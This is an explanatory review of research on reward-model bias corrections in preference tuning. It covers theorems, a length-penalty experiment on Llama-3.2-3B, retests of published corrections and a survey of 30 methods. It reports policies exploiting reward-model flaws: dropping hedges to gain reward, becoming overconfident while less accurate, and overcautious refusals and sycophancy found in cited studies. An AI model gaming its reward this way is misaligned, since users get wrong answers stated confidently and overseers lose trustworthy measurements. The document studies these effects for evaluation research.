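Removing the reward for length makes the trained model better if the starting model's longer answers tend to be worse, and worse if they tend to be better. The audit data and the rewards are the same in all four cases, so every score computed from them is also the same.

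Confidence falls in the row for harmful substitution, so the example doesn't show that training exploits a second trait more than before. Changing the first correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 fixes this, because confidence then rises by 0.5 and the proof still works.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the audit answers come from somewhere other than the starting model. If they come from the starting model and β is known, a developer can estimate the outcome by weighting each answer according to how much more often the trained model would give it. The estimate is unreliable if training favours answers that the starting model rarely wrote.

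The theorem also shows only that audit scores can mislead, not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on labels with varying amounts of noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their performance in best-of-n selection and 0.61 with their performance in PPO. Audit scores are therefore useful for choosing a reward model, but they can't prove that a correction worked.

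According to the second theorem, a developer can always identify the outcome from the changes in true quality and in every unwanted trait, measured in the two trained models' own answers. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. It assumes that rewards and traits are bounded, that the traits are distinct and can vary separately, and that the developer has a complete list of the unwanted ones. In practice, nobody has a complete list or a direct measure of true quality. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a clean result means only that no substitution occurred among the traits measured.

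Rankings don't show the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. In the earlier example with two answers about sleep, if β had been 0.25, halving the rewards would cut the share of long answers from 98% to 88%. A length correction usually changes the spread of rewards, so some of its effect may come from the change in scale.

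### A length penalty and trivia questions

To test for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using a Skywork reward model and prompts from UltraFeedback. They subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens and did four runs at each of three values of λ. On TriviaQA, the model answered each question in its own words and gave a probability that its answer was right.

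| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Answers changed when the user objects | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

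With the penalty set to λ = 8, the model wrote shorter answers and kept its MMLU score, but it got many more trivia questions wrong and sounded slightly more confident. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether an answer was right. With no penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their pre-training-run levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution. They suggest that dropping hedges increases the policy's reward because hedges use tokens and reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

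The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase and higher confidence for only 0.04, so the model mainly became worse at trivia without becoming less confident. The cause is less clear, because Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores for confidence in these answers.

The penalty was also severe. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens avoided a penalty of 2.7 points of reward. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer with those tokens would have to beat one without them in 94% of comparisons to offset the penalty. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) notes that adding a length penalty often lowers performance even when the main reward is for correct answers, where sounding confident earns nothing extra. Li and colleagues found the same with subtracted penalties.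 A harsh penalty may have harmed accuracy directly, with the small rise in confidence as a side effect. Researchers could test this by shortening answers to 170 tokens in another way, such as with a multiplied reward, and checking whether trivia accuracy still falls.

A third possibility is that the penalized model declined to answer more often. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure refusals. They consider this explanation unlikely, partly because the grader compared responses with reference answers, but a refusal would fail that comparison too.

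The result comes from one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. With four runs at each setting, the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 is 0.29 to 0.52, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Training was also far from the optimum that the theorems describe. For answer lengths with a standard deviation of 60 tokens, the formula for the best policy gives an impossible cut of (0.08 / 0.02) · 60² = 14,400 tokens.

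Evidence from other studies makes substitution more plausible in general. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, which they traced to overcautious refusals. A separate audit of the Skywork reward model found that it rewarded 10 of 17 suspect traits that a stronger judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. These findings show that other flaws could be exploited, but not that the length penalty increased their exploitation.

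The classification also depends on which traits are tracked. If Lamparth and colleagues had tracked only sycophancy, which didn't change significantly, they would have classified the same runs as overcorrection. They had some reason to expect sycophancy to rise. Eight models wrote 14,375 replies to Reddit users whom others had judged to be at fault, and the replies that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter, after accounting for the model and the prompt. When the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, that verdict had no reliable link with length. An earlier abstract of *Reward Bias Substitution*, on the ICML conference website, describes a link that reverses direction when human and AI judges disagree. The current version doesn't make this claim, so the connection between brevity and sycophancy remains unsettled.

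Nobody appears to have published a reply to the paper yet.

### Testing published corrections again

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-64 selection. One, from *One Bias After Another*, removes a direction for length from inside the reward model. The other, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores.

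On AlpacaEval prompts, Huang and colleagues' method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The length-controlled win rate in the table compares answers chosen with the correction to answers chosen without it.

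| Reward model | Same-prompt correlation before | After | Win rate | Maths accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 32.8%, 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 71.5%, 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 68.3%, 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 71.9%, 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 65.8%, 66.2% |

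All four newer models ended up favouring shorter answers to the same prompt, probably because mixing prompts exaggerated the relation between reward and length. If reward rises by 0.005 per token across prompts but only 0.001 within them, subtracting the overall slope leaves a slope of −0.004 within each prompt. The error was reversed on maths problems, where all five corrected models favoured longer solutions. That would happen if hard problems led to long solutions with low rewards.

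These results are good evidence that a correction can pass its own check and still leave a bias where it matters. They are weaker evidence that Huang and colleagues' method does harm, because every win rate was within two points of 50% and Lamparth and colleagues tried only one setting, without tuning it. Huang and colleagues had also reported gains of about 7 to 9.5 points when they used the corrected rewards for DPO. The method from *One Bias After Another* did better, as described earlier, but Lamparth and Fein led that study too, and its direction came from answers to the same prompt, which suits this test.

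*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used another model's score of each response as the reward and varied how much it corrected that score for length. With no correction, training shortened responses by 35%. With the full correction, which was supposed to make the reward unbiased, training lengthened them by 34%, up to the limit that the researchers had set.

### A survey of 30 methods

Lamparth and colleagues then classified 30 published works on reducing bias in preference tuning, including most of the length corrections covered earlier. Five show quality falling in at least one setting, though two of these do so only in the new tests. Twelve others report better answers from trained models or best-of-n selection but don't track enough other traits to rule out substitution. This group includes ODIN, *Bias Fitting*, the methods of Shen, Cai and Kim and their colleagues, and *Beyond Reward Hacking*,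 which targets several biases at once. The remaining thirteen don't isolate or measure the correction's effect on quality. None of the 30 provides the evidence needed to certify that a mitigation succeeded.

This finding shows only that measurements are missing. The standard is new, and many of the 30 may well meet it. The five failures also vary in strength. In one, the win rate of Park and colleagues' length penalty on Reddit summaries drops from about 56% to 45% at one value of β. Park and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. With 256 test prompts, the drop is about 2.5 standard errors, which would be convincing for a single planned comparison but is less convincing for one of several settings.

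### What a credible claim would report

Lamparth and colleagues give a checklist for anyone who claims to have removed a bias. Combined with the case for frontiers, it suggests that a claim to have balanced length and quality should report:

- Length and quality separately, at several strengths of the new method and of well-tuned rivals, so that readers can see the whole frontier.
- Results from answers that the trained model wrote, next to those of a model trained the same way without the correction. Correlations on a reward benchmark aren't enough, and any correlation should be within prompts.
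- Quality as measured by something other than the training reward. *What Broke &amp; Why* likewise recommends a separate judge kept out of training. Tests should include questions that the model answers in its own words, since MMLU alone would have missed the drop in trivia accuracy.
- Changes in traits that the method didn't target, at least confidence and sycophancy, and preferably also refusals, hedging and formatting. Researchers should name these traits before they see the results.
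- The spread of rewards before and after the correction, to show whether a change of scale explains the outcome.
- Results for at least two starting models from different families, with several runs of each and margins of error.
- Results for weaker versions of the correction if quality falls. If a weaker version improves quality, the original went too far. If none does, the correction removed something that readers needed.

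Lamparth and colleagues' training experiment doesn't meet everything on this list, because it used only one starting model. The extra work is affordable for small models, since each of their experiments either ran on a single rented GPU or used models through an API. For the largest models, a developer could first test corrections with best-of-n selection, which requires no training, and then do full training runs only for those that pass.
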